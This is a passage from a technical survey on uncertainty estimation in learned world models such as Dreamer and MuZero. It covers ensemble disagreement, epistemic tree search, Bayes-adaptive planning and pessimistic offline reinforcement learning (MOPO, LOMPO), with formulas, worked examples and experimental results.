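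The estimate was right about every step in this example, but it measured only *local* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the next transition from a given latent state. A planner that commits to a whole sequence needs *trajectory-level* uncertainty, which also includes errors made earlier in the sequence.

One remedy is to carry the earlier uncertainty forward. Wen and colleagues give each imagined step a trust value between 0 and 1 and multiply these values along the rollout. If trust is 0.5 on the ice and 1 afterwards, the product stays at 0.5. In one navigation test, using this product to choose actions cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190.

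Accumulating uncertainty over a rollout helps less if the estimate is about equally low at every step, as it was from familiar starting states in *Biased Dreams*. The total then grows at about the same rate in every rollout, so it measures little more than the number of steps.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared disagreement with exactly such a step count. The model in this test predicts the physical state of a four-legged robot from recorded states and actions, not a latent state learned from images. Five prediction heads share most of their network. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, higher than that of the step count. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put all cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

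But the disagreement was far smaller than the error, which was 8.3 times as large even one step ahead. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 4.6% did at 100 steps.

The released code contributes to this problem. After each step, it averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all five heads, so their differences can't build up. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33%. Multiplying every penalty by the same number can't fix the original estimate, because the required factor rises from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. The test covers one robot with one gait, and Singh didn't train a policy to see whether the wrong scale affects its behaviour.

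As with Singh's robot, the predictors in *Biased Dreams* all take the same imagined path as input, so their disagreement couldn't accumulate. That design alone doesn't explain the bad result, since disagreement still ranked errors well for the robot. The results probably differ because errors in a physical state often produce unfamiliar inputs, which make the predictors disagree more at the next step, while Dreamer's errors apparently lead back to familiar latent states.

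### In and out of support

Vakalis tested whether disagreement among models stays informative when the agent moves away from its training data. The test used five PreJEPA predictors for the simulated cheetah, trained separately on the same frozen image encoder, so their predicted latent states are directly comparable. Vakalis compared their disagreement with the distance between the predicted and real image features.

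The rank correlation between disagreement and real error was 0.678 when the situations and actions came from a trained policy. With random behaviour, it was 0.027, and the 95% interval included zero. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situations and the planned actions separately. Disagreement became less informative as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour.

A natural correction is to raise the uncertainty estimate for cases far from the training data. Vakalis averaged the percentile of the disagreement with a score for distance from the training data, with equal weight. This raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024 on the PreJEPA models. Vakalis then applied the formula unchanged to other kinds of models.

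| Models tested | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three runs | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel, three runs | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combined score was slightly but reliably worse than disagreement alone in both cases. Vakalis therefore recommends using a model's own disagreement by default and retesting any correction on each new kind of model. Both tests used the same task and a similar design, so a different correction might still transfer.

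The TD-MPC2 result is the most relevant to MuZero, because TD-MPC2 trains a reward head and a value head on imagined latent states. The correlation is encouraging, but it pools conditions close to the training data with conditions far from it. If disagreement and error are both higher in the distant conditions, the pooled correlation can be high even if disagreement can't identify the worst prediction within any one condition. A planner needs disagreement to do this when it compares several plans from the same situation. The test also measured error in the predicted end state, not in rewards or returns.

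### A case where uncertainty prevented accidents

Seo and colleagues tested whether an uncertainty estimate could make a robot safer. Their *latent safety filter* checks each action that a robot's controller or human operator proposes, and replaces it with a safer one if the model predicts that it will lead to a failure. The filter gives every imagined state a safety margin:

$$\ell = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

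Here $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative for failures the model has learned to recognise, $u$ is the disagreement about the transition into the state, $\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is also negative when $u > \epsilon$, so the filter treats a very uncertain transition as a failure.

The filter then scores a path mainly by its lowest margin. If the margins along a path are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6, the filter avoids it because of the −0.2, even though the path ends in a state that looks safe. This matters when a model's prediction jumps back to a familiar state, as it did with the imagined car in the danger zone, because disagreement about the jump itself is enough to flag the path.

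Seo and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to whole runs, which avoids treating successive steps as independent. For each held-back run, they found the level that only a small share of its uncertainty values exceeded. They then chose a threshold at least as high as most of these levels. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, for example, the threshold is the 95th smallest level.

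In a test with a simple simulated car, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, even though the training data never showed the car entering the danger zone. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%. A method that used only the predicted latent state, without the action that led there, correctly classified 56% of unsafe states.

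In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one. The filters below were all built on the same kind of generative world model, and each was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
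| Known failures and predicted randomness | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and uncorrected ensemble spread | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Some of the improvement could come from intervening more often. But the filter based on predicted randomness intervened about as often as the one based on epistemic uncertainty and had more failures, so the epistemic estimate seems to have triggered interventions at better moments. The uncorrected spread gave the lowest failure rate, but it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

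Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with one that considered only known failures. But they warn that a model can still be wrong about a transition that looks familiar.

These results are compatible with *Biased Dreams*. The filter relies on high disagreement to flag the step where the model moves into states unlike its training data. That flag carries over to later steps, so disagreement doesn't have to keep rising with the total error for 50 steps.

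### What counts as error

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report a more favourable result for another Dreamer-type model. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested three internal signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. All three tracked the model's prediction error. One measures how much the predicted latent state varies when the same model generates it from different random noise. Another measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again.

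The test compared sequences with one another, whereas Berger and colleagues tracked uncertainty and error through each rollout. A signal can identify which sequences a model will predict badly without showing when the predictions go wrong. The sequences also came from tasks with very different amounts of data, with the 20 smallest tasks supplying only 0.7% of the frames. A signal could therefore do fairly well by separating tasks with little data from tasks with much more.

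Decoding and re-encoding a latent state may also miss some plausible errors. Hansen and Wang describe how their model reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data. Because the wrong maze resembles the training data, its latent state could be almost unchanged after decoding and re-encoding.

The tests also measure different kinds of error, including errors in body positions, image features and accidents. An uncertainty estimate that does well on one may do badly on another. For example, a model that misplaces a robot by a metre can still predict the right reward if the reward depends only on speed, but an error of a centimetre can make it fail to predict a collision.

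### What should carry over to MuZero

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a plain MuZero model. Filos and colleagues found that a related DeepMind agent's estimates were less consistent on new game levels, but they averaged over whole levels. Oren and colleagues used visit counts to estimate local uncertainty when searching with MuZero's value-equivalent model. They used random network distillation only with the true model or a model trained by reconstruction, so their experiments don't show whether a network can estimate uncertainty from MuZero's latent states.

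An uncertainty estimator that takes only the latent state and the action as input can't detect a wrong imagined state if that state matches the latent state of a familiar situation. For the same reason, it can't distinguish observations that the encoder maps to the same latent state. This limitation should apply however the model was trained, but MuZero may be especially prone to it because its training allows different observations to share a latent state.

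The loss of accuracy outside the training data would also be a problem for MuZero. He et al. found that MuZero's policy prior steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. If disagreement behaves as it did in the PreJEPA models, it will be most informative for those actions. It would then be least informative for plans the agent's own policy would avoid, which is where the agent most needs a warning.

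Detecting model error is also harder when a planner searches for the best plan than it was in most of these tests, which used a policy's actions or actions fixed in advance. Suppose a model greatly overrates 100 plans and the uncertainty estimate flags 95 of them. A planner that avoids flagged plans will still choose one of the other five if the model rates it above every accurately rated plan. This can happen even when uncertainty and error are highly correlated on average.

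The attractor may not carry over to MuZero. Dreamer trains its predicted latent states to match those encoded from observations, which could be what pulls rollouts back to familiar regions. MuZero's loss, as Grimm and colleagues set it out, compares only rewards and values, so it doesn't directly train imagined states to match encoded ones. Imagined states might therefore drift into regions without training data, where disagreement would rise and give a useful warning. However, MuZero rescales its latent states to a fixed range, which could keep them from becoming as extreme as the unstable predictions of a physical-state model. Variants of MuZero that do train imagined states to match encoded ones are closer to Dreamer in this respect.

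The growing position error in *Biased Dreams* is also weak evidence about MuZero, whose model doesn't need to represent positions that don't affect rewards. The inflated rewards are more worrying, because MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards directly. But MuZero replans after every move, so errors have less time to build up than in an uncorrected 50-step rollout.

A fairly simple direct test would be to train several reward heads on the same model, measure how much their predicted reward totals disagree for each short action sequence, and use a simulator to check whether, among sequences from the same state, those with more disagreement have larger errors. Sequences to which the policy prior assigns low probability and sequences that the search selects would each need a separate analysis. Value heads would need a similar test against real returns, since they supply most of the estimate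 in a short search.

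## Carrying uncertainty through tree search

To judge how far to trust a whole plan, a planner has to combine the uncertainty of every predicted reward along the path with that of the value at the end, and then use the total when it compares plans. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search does neither, because it was designed for known models. With a learned model, it converges on the plan that is best in the model, even if the training data contain nothing like that plan.

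Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search, which Oren and colleagues developed for AlphaZero and MuZero, stores a measure of uncertainty for each prediction in the tree and passes it back to the root along with the returns.

### Backing up variances

When ordinary search adds a node, it stores a predicted reward and a predicted value. The epistemic version also stores a variance for each, which describes how much the prediction could differ among models that fit the same data. Its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$, is in the same units as the reward. The reward variance comes from an estimator outside the tree, such as visit counts or random network distillation.

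The search then works back from the leaf. If $G^k$ is the estimated return from the $k$-th latent state on the path, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(G^k) = \operatorname{Var}(r^{k+1}) + \gamma^2\, \operatorname{Var}(G^{k+1})$$

At the leaf, the return is the predicted value, so the search starts with the variance of that value. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$.

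This formula assumes that errors in the different predictions are independent. That may be reasonable for a table with a separate entry for each state, but not for a neural network that makes all the predictions. Oren and colleagues therefore also give a bound that holds for any correlation, which adds discounted standard deviations instead of variances:

$$\sigma(G^k) \le \sigma(r^{k+1}) + \gamma\, \sigma(G^{k+1})$$

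Correlation matters again when the search averages many simulations, because the same networks produce all the estimates and may make the same mistake in each. Oren and colleagues use the largest value the standard deviation of the average could have, which is the average of the individual standard deviations:

$$\sigma(Q) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(G_i)$$

If every estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4, the bound is also 0.4, whether the search has visited the action 16 times or 16,000. The bound overstates the uncertainty if some of the errors cancel, but it keeps a planner's estimated uncertainty from shrinking just because the planner runs more simulations of the same model.

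Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe a common variant of tree search that does treat visits as evidence, using an action's visit count to estimate how precise its value is. They warn that neural network estimates may be both correlated and biased. The problem is worst when parallel simulations reach the same leaf, because a deterministic network returns the same number each time. Their algorithm merges these duplicates so that they don't count as new evidence, but merging can't remove an error that the network makes at several different leaves.

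### How uncertain is the value at the leaf?

The value head predicts a sum of many future rewards, so its uncertainty depends on how well the data cover everything the agent might do after the leaf. To estimate it, Oren and colleagues use the *uncertainty Bellman equation*, which Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed in 2018:

$$u(s,a) = \eta(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, u(s',a')$$

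Here $\eta$ is the local uncertainty about one step, as a variance, and $u$ is an upper bound on the variance of the value. The equation has the same form as the Bellman update, with local uncertainty in place of reward, so an extra network output can learn $u$ in much the same way as the value head learns values.

If every future step has a local variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), then $u = 0.01/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $u$ is about 0.053, a standard deviation of 0.23. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, $u$ is about 1.67, a standard deviation of 1.3.

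A value estimate can be uncertain even if the agent has a perfect model of the rules. AlphaZero can simulate moves from any chess position, but its value head learned from the positions in its own games, so its estimate for a very different position may be unreliable.

The network output that predicts $u$ has the same weakness, since it may give a low number in a state unlike any in its training data. Oren and colleagues guard against this by using the larger of the network's prediction and $\eta/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is the total if every later step were as uncertain as the next one. With their discount of $\gamma = 0.995$ in Deep Sea, one of their test tasks, $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ is about 100, so an unfamiliar next step makes the whole value very uncertain whatever the network predicts.

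### Choosing with uncertainty

During the search, the agent replaces the average return $Q$ in MuZero's selection formula with

$$Q + \beta \sigma$$

The bonus for a high prior and few visits stays the same. A positive $\beta$ makes the search choose uncertain actions more often, which helps an agent explore, and a negative $\beta$ makes it choose them less often.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent compares two plans, each with two predicted rewards followed by a leaf value. Plan A has an estimated return of 0.8, and its variances are 0.01 for the first reward, 0.04 for the second and 0.25 for the leaf value. Its total variance is

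$$0.01 + 0.81 \times 0.04 + 0.6561 \times 0.25 \approx 0.206$$

so $\sigma$ is about 0.45. Plan B has a lower estimated return of 0.6, but each of its three variances is only 0.01, so its $\sigma$ is about 0.16.

| Plan | Estimated return | $\sigma$ | Score with $\beta = 1$ | Score with $\beta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| A, with its leaf mistaken for a familiar state | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.58 |

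An exploring agent chooses A. A cautious agent chooses B if the penalty is large enough, but it still prefers A when $\beta$ is between about −0.67 and 0.

Suppose the encoder or the dynamics function gives A's leaf the latent state of a familiar situation, as with the icy patch that looked like a dry floor. The estimator's variance for the leaf is then 0.01 instead of 0.25, so A's score rises to 0.58 and the cautious agent chooses A. The search combined the variances correctly, but the leaf's variance was too low.

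Even a partial underestimate of the leaf's variance can put A ahead of B. About four fifths of A's variance comes from the leaf, and if the estimator gives half the leaf's true variance, A scores slightly higher than B. Adding standard deviations instead of variances doesn't prevent the error. With the correct leaf variance, B scores 0.33 and A scores 0.12, but the mistaken leaf variance raises A's score to 0.44.

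### Writing programs and crossing the Deep Sea

Oren and colleagues tested their method only with a positive $\beta$, on tasks where an agent has to explore to find any reward.

In one set of experiments, agents wrote programs in SUBLEQ, a programming language with a single instruction. An agent chose one of 16 memory addresses at a time, up to ten in total, so there were about a trillion possible programs. It received a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The easier task, negating positive numbers, can be solved with two addresses. The shortest known solution to the harder task, outputting the input unchanged, is one of about 17 million sequences of six addresses.

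The agents were versions of AlphaZero, which could simulate the language exactly, and they ran 32 simulations per move. On the harder task, AlphaZero with epistemic search needed far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero to find a correct program, on average over 15 runs. This was true with both kinds of visit count. One counted complete states, including the program written so far. The other used only the example input and output before and after running the program, so programs with the same effect on the example were counted together. The agent found a solution much sooner with the second count because it didn't waste time on changes that had no effect.

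Merging states helped in this case. The same count could harm a cautious planner if two programs behaved alike on the example but one failed on other inputs.

The other main test was Deep Sea, a square grid that an agent crosses from top to bottom, moving one column left or right at each row. The only substantial reward, 1 point, is in the bottom right corner. Each correct step carries a tiny penalty, so an agent that follows its early experience learns to avoid those steps. In a 40 by 40 grid, an agent that moves at random has less than a 1 in 500 billion chance of reaching the goal in an episode.

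Oren and colleagues compared epistemic search with ordinary search and with a third version that used the same kinds of uncertainty estimates but added them only when choosing the final action. The difference between the third version and epistemic search shows the benefit of passing uncertainty through the tree.

| Model used for planning | Source of local uncertainty | Version | Runs that reached the goal | Average steps to the goal in those runs |
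|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | Random network distillation | Epistemic search | 94% of 35 | 10,539 |
| True model | Random network distillation | Uncertainty at the root only | 91% of 35 | 22,801 |
| MuZero's latent model | Visit counts | Epistemic search | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |
| MuZero's latent model | Visit counts | Uncertainty at the root only | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| Model trained by reconstruction | Random network distillation | Epistemic search | 95% of 20 | 15,241 |
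| Model trained by reconstruction | Random network distillation | Uncertainty at the root only | 85% of 20 | 22,497 |

Ordinary search never reached the goal in 20 runs with any of the three models. With MuZero's model, the averages probably understate the advantage of epistemic search, because they exclude the 43% of runs in which the third version failed to reach the goal within its budget of 35,000 steps.

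AlphaZero with epistemic search also learned the task despite large random variation in the rewards. In a 50 by 50 version, the reward averaged 1 at the goal and 0 at the opposite corner, with a standard deviation of 1 at both, so an agent had to visit each corner several times to find out which was better. Oren and colleagues don't report the same test for MuZero.

### What the MuZero runs left out

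The visit counts in the MuZero runs were based on true environment states, not latent states. During planning, the agent ran the imagined actions in a copy of the environment to find the state they would lead to, then looked up how often it had taken the next action in that state. Oren and colleagues chose this design to test the search with a reliable source of local uncertainty.

The output that predicts value uncertainty did take MuZero's latent states as input. According to Oren and colleagues, it supplied most of the uncertainty in familiar parts of the grid, where the counts soon made the local term negligible. But the runs don't show whether an agent could detect a new transition from its latent states alone. The cautious agent in the worked example made its mistake because it failed to do this.

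Using the true environment also hid a problem with the variance formula, which adds the uncertainty of each reward as though the latent state before it were correct. After an error in the dynamics function, later steps can look safe although the planner is wrong about where it will be. This did not show in the MuZero runs because the count at each step was correct for the state the agent would really reach, even if the imagined latent state was wrong.

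Oren and colleagues propose a way to carry this growing uncertainty forward. After the first unfamiliar transition, the search would assign the maximum possible uncertainty to every later reward and value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.995, the standard deviation of a later value would be 200. This makes sense for exploration because it gives the agent a strong reason to visit the unfamiliar transition. But a cautious agent using the same rule would reject almost any plan with even one unfamiliar step, including harmless plans. The MuZero runs succeeded without the rule, so Oren and colleagues conclude that exploration doesn't need it if the local estimates are reliable.

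The model trained by reconstruction did something similar without an explicit rule. Oren and colleagues trained random network distillation only on real states, so the distillation error tended to rise when the model's predicted states drifted away from anything real. This works because the model predicts states in the same form as the environment's own. MuZero's predicted latent states can differ from its encoded ones without making the predictions made from them worse, so the same method could give false alarms. It would also miss a wrong state that happened to match a familiar one.

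### Turning optimism into caution

Oren and colleagues also propose using their method for cautious search, with a negative $\beta$. They think this would suit learning from fixed datasets and reanalyse, in which MuZero repeats its search on stored games, but they didn't test it.

The theory behind the method uses a positive $\beta$ and doesn't carry over directly to a negative one. Oren and colleagues prove that if only the rewards are uncertain, the true value of the best policy is below the highest value of $Q + \beta\sigma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\beta = 1/\sqrt{\delta}$ (about 4.5 for 95% confidence). The proof requires the upper bound to hold only for the truly optimal policy, which doesn't depend on the model's errors.

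A cautious planner needs a lower limit on the value of the plan it chooses, and that choice depends on the errors. Suppose there are 50 plans, and each has an independent 5% chance of being worth less than its lowered estimate. The chance that at least one is worth less than its lowered estimate is about 92%, and the planner tends to choose such plans because their estimates are too high. The proof also assumes that reward predictions are right on average, but researchers have found systematic overestimates in Dreamer and TD-MPC2. It doesn't cover a learned dynamics function either, because errors in transitions affect the return in a more complicated way than errors in rewards.

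A test of cautious search would also have to account for the policy prior. For exploration, Oren and colleagues had to replace the usual prior because it could steer the search away from new actions. They used a uniform prior in Deep Sea and trained a separate exploration prior for SUBLEQ. In cautious search, the usual prior could help instead, because it already favours familiar actions. A cautious MuZero might therefore do well even if its uncertainty estimates were poor. Running the search with both the usual prior and a uniform one would separate the two effects.

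### Cautious search with the wrong rules

Some tests of cautious tree search have used models that predict the actual state instead of a latent one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of three simplified Atari games but let the agent keep planning with the old ones. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent could no longer shoot from five of the ten positions, but its model still predicted that it could.

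After each real move, the agent compared the next state its model had predicted with the one that followed, and a neural network learned to predict the squared difference between them. The search used this predicted error to give uncertain actions a smaller exploration bonus, sometimes remove an uncertain action from the tree, and give less weight to returns from uncertain paths. None of these adjustments subtracts points from a plan's estimated return, as a negative $\beta$ does.

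In Space Invaders, ordinary search scored 18.4 with the correct rules and 16.3 with the wrong ones. When Kohankhaki and colleagues gave the cautious search the exact size of every error, most versions scored higher than ordinary search with the correct rules. Avoiding model errors can't fully explain this, because the correct rules have none. Perhaps avoiding positions where the rules were wrong also concentrated the search on better moves. Testing an agent that had to learn the sizes of the errors is more realistic. Across the experiments, Kohankhaki and colleagues report that cautious search outperformed ordinary search with the wrong rules.

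In a small test environment, they also found that learning to correct the model was much harder than learning where it is wrong. This is encouraging for cautious planning in general, but their method needs a real next state to compare with the predicted one. In MuZero, one could compare the predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next observation, but this would count harmless differences as errors.

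### Planning over several possible models

A single number for uncertainty doesn't show which errors are correlated. If a model is wrong about how slippery a floor is, it will be wrong at every step the robot takes on that floor. *Bayes-adaptive* planning handles this by keeping several models and tracking how probable each one is at each step of the plan.

Suppose two models are equally probable at first. One predicts that the robot will slip with probability 0.8 on each step, the other with probability 0.2. The chance of a slip on the first step is 0.5. If the robot slips, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first model to 0.8, which makes the chance of a second slip 0.68. The chance of two slips in a row is therefore 0.34. A planner that picked a model afresh at each step, with equal probability, would get 0.25. A search that tracks these updates can also plan around what the robot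 would learn, for example by having it take one careful step and turn back if it slips.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to learning from fixed datasets. They trained 6 to 13 models on the same data, depending on the task. Each model predicts the next state and the reward. At each imagined step, the search draws an outcome from the models according to their current probabilities, then uses that outcome to update the probabilities. Each node in the tree therefore contains both a state and the models' probabilities at that point.

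The models can all be wrong where data are missing, so the search also subtracts a penalty from the reward when their predictions disagree. This makes it a form of pessimistic tree search, although it applies the penalty at each step instead of through a total $\sigma$ for the plan.

The actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so the search can't try them all. It starts with one action at a node and adds more as it visits the node more often. With the most common setting, it considers about eight actions in 50 simulations.

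Chen and colleagues prove that with enough simulations, the search comes close to the best value in the penalised model. The steps of their proof imply that at depth $d$, the part of the error that depends on the number of simulations $E$ shrinks in proportion to $E^{-1/(10d)}$. Halving it at a depth of 5 would take $2^{50}$ times as many simulations, so the result gives little assurance about a search with 50 simulations. It also applies to the penalised model, not the real environment.

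### How much did the search and the penalty help?

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets from three simulated robots, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Their agent averaged 80.3, and the best other model-based method they compared averaged 76.5. Updating the beliefs made predictions more accurate overall on 10 of the 12 datasets.

In a separate set of runs with different code, they removed the search and the penalty. These are the average scores:

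| Version | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updates, no tree search | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Belief updates and tree search | 74.5 | 60.6 |

The penalty raised the average by about 14 points with tree search and about 16 without it. It therefore seems to protect the agent from model errors in general, and the results don't suggest that it is especially useful in tree search. With tree search, removing the penalty raised the score on 4 of the 12 datasets, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. But on one dataset for the half-cheetah robot, removing it cut the score from 76 to 27.

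The penalty weight also ranged from 0.5 to 100 across the datasets. The same level of disagreement evidently warrants more caution in some tasks than in others, so a single fixed $\beta$ seems unlikely to work for a cautious MuZero across tasks.

Tree search added 3 to 5 points but made training take about ten times as long, with an average of 41 hours per dataset compared with 4 without it. Chen and colleagues limited the computation by searching from only a tenth of the imagined states. The finished agent doesn't search but acts from a policy network that learned from the search results, so these experiments measure what pessimistic search contributes to training, not how well it protects an agent when it chooses actions.

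Chen and colleagues also ran Sampled EfficientZero, a MuZero variant for continuous actions, on the same datasets. It took about 89 hours on average and performed much worse. It has a single latent model and doesn't explicitly account for uncertainty, but it also learns its model and policy together, which they think makes learning from limited data harder. So the comparison can't show how much of the gap a penalty for uncertainty would close.

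A further problem with bringing Bayes-adaptive search to MuZero is that separately trained MuZero models have different latent coordinates, so one model can't assign a probability to another's latent state. Chen and colleagues can update their beliefs because all their models predict the same physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, so each model can assign a probability to any outcome. With MuZero, the planner could still compare the models' predicted rewards, but in a task with few rewards its beliefs would hardly change. Several dynamics functions could instead share one encoder, which would give them common coordinates. But if that encoder mapped ice and dry floor to the same latent state, the planner couldn't tell which of the two the robot was about to cross, whatever its beliefs about the dynamics functions.

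## Pessimistic planning from fixed datasets in latent space

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, so it can't try the plans its model overrates and discover that they fail. If its reward head wrongly predicts 50 points for the untried lever, training keeps using that prediction to compute values and policy targets, and the error shows up only when the finished agent pulls the lever. Offline learning matters most in fields such as health care and driving, where recordings are plentiful but trial and error is dangerous.

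The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means choosing actions by an estimate of return that is lowered more when uncertainty is greater. Many offline methods apply this reduction to the reward at each imagined step, as Chen and colleagues did in their Bayes-adaptive tree search.

### How large the penalty has to be

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out when such a penalty makes the estimate safe. They start from the gap between a policy's return in the model, $\tilde J(\pi)$, and its real return, $J(\pi)$. Imagine that the policy runs in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment afterwards. With $j = 0$ this gives the real return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the model's. Each extra step in the model changes the return only through the state where that step ends, so the gap is a sum of one-step differences:

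$$\tilde J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[G(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[v_\pi(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[v_\pi(s')\right]$$

The average in the sum is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The formula assumes that the agent knows the reward function.

The agent can't compute $G$, because it doesn't know the true value function. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $G$ is at most this range times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. Let $u(s,a)$ be an estimate of that distance and set $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If $u$ is at least as large as the true distance for every state and action, then

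$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\,\right]$$

The right side is the policy's return in the model with the penalised reward $r - \lambda u$, so the agent can maximise this return without interacting with the environment.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the model predicts with probability 1 that an action leads to a state worth 10. The action actually leads there 80% of the time and otherwise to a state worth 0, so the model overestimates its value by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The distance is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 9, so the penalty is also 1.8. If $u$ were 0.05, the penalty would be 0.45 and the action would still be overvalued by 1.35. If the other state were worth 9 instead of 0, the model would overestimate the action's value by 0.18, and a penalty of 1.8 would be ten times the error.

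Requiring $u$ to be large enough everywhere is demanding, but it deals with the selection problem that troubles cautious search. The planner can pick whichever policy looks best, and its estimate for that policy still won't be too high. Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \max_\pi \left[\, J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ that a policy meets in the model. The factor of 2 is there because a good policy can lose out twice. The model may underrate it by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. For the policy that collected the data, $u$ should be small, so the agent should do almost as well as the behaviour it learned from.

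With MuZero's Atari discount, $\lambda$ would be about 332. A 1% error in the predicted probabilities would then subtract 3.3 points from the reward at each step, when the largest possible reward is 1. That penalty is too large to be practical, and Yu and colleagues instead choose $\lambda$ by hand.

Their $u$ is also a heuristic. They trained several networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and set $u$ to the largest predicted standard deviation. They compared this with ensemble disagreement and, where the simulator allowed it, with the true model error. All these models predict physical states. The table gives average returns.

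| Task | Predicted spread | Ensemble disagreement | True model error | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running as in the data | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 | 6,409 |
| Walker, walking as in the data | 1,916 | 1,924 | – | 1,421 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping instead of running | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,819 | −981 |
| Ant, running at a 30° angle instead of straight | 2,531 | 2,256 | – | 19 |

The penalty made the most difference on the last two tasks, where the policy had to go beyond the data to do well, although the jumping scores without a penalty varied enormously between runs. With the penalty, an ant rewarded for running at 45° came close to the best recorded episode, but it failed at 60° and 90°.

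The method did worst on narrow data. On recordings of a hopping robot that included expert runs, it scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while simple imitation scored 111.9. A similar agent without the penalty scored 56.0, so excessive caution may partly explain the low score. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the dataset contains it. The guarantee is weak if $\lambda u$ is large even along the expert's path.

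MOReL, a method from the same year, ends an imagined run with a negative reward as soon as the models disagree by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in a gradual penalty, because the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to states similar to those in the dataset. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the cutoff and the gradual penalty as parts that one algorithm can combine.

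### The condition in a latent space

In MOPO the states are physical quantities, so a predicted next state can be compared with the real one. In a learned latent space, the latent state that the encoder computes from the next observation takes the place of the real next state. The condition then makes sense only if the current latent state and action determine the probability of each next latent state and reward.

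An encoder that merges situations can break this assumption. For the delivery robot that can't tell glossy ice from a dry floor, the penalty would have to cover an error of 11 points, but the ensemble's disagreement is close to zero. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the disagreement is so small that any reasonable multiple of it is also close to zero.

A penalty based on the distance between latent states can also be large where a value-equivalent model needs none. $G$ compares the values of next states, not the states themselves. If the rewards are correct and the model gives the right Bellman update of $v_\pi$, $G$ averages zero over the policy's actions, even when the predicted latent states are far from the encoded ones.

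For a MuZero-style model it would make more sense to state the condition in points. Because the model also learns its rewards, $u$ would have to satisfy

$$u(z,a) \ \ge\ \left|\tilde r - r\right| + \gamma\,\left|G\right|$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Disagreement among reward heads and value heads has the right units for this. Whether it is ever large enough is another matter, since all the heads read the same latent state.

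### LOMPO: a penalty on latent transitions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) extends MOPO to robots that learn from camera images. Its method, LOMPO, uses a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's. A decoder reconstructs the images, so the model isn't value-equivalent.

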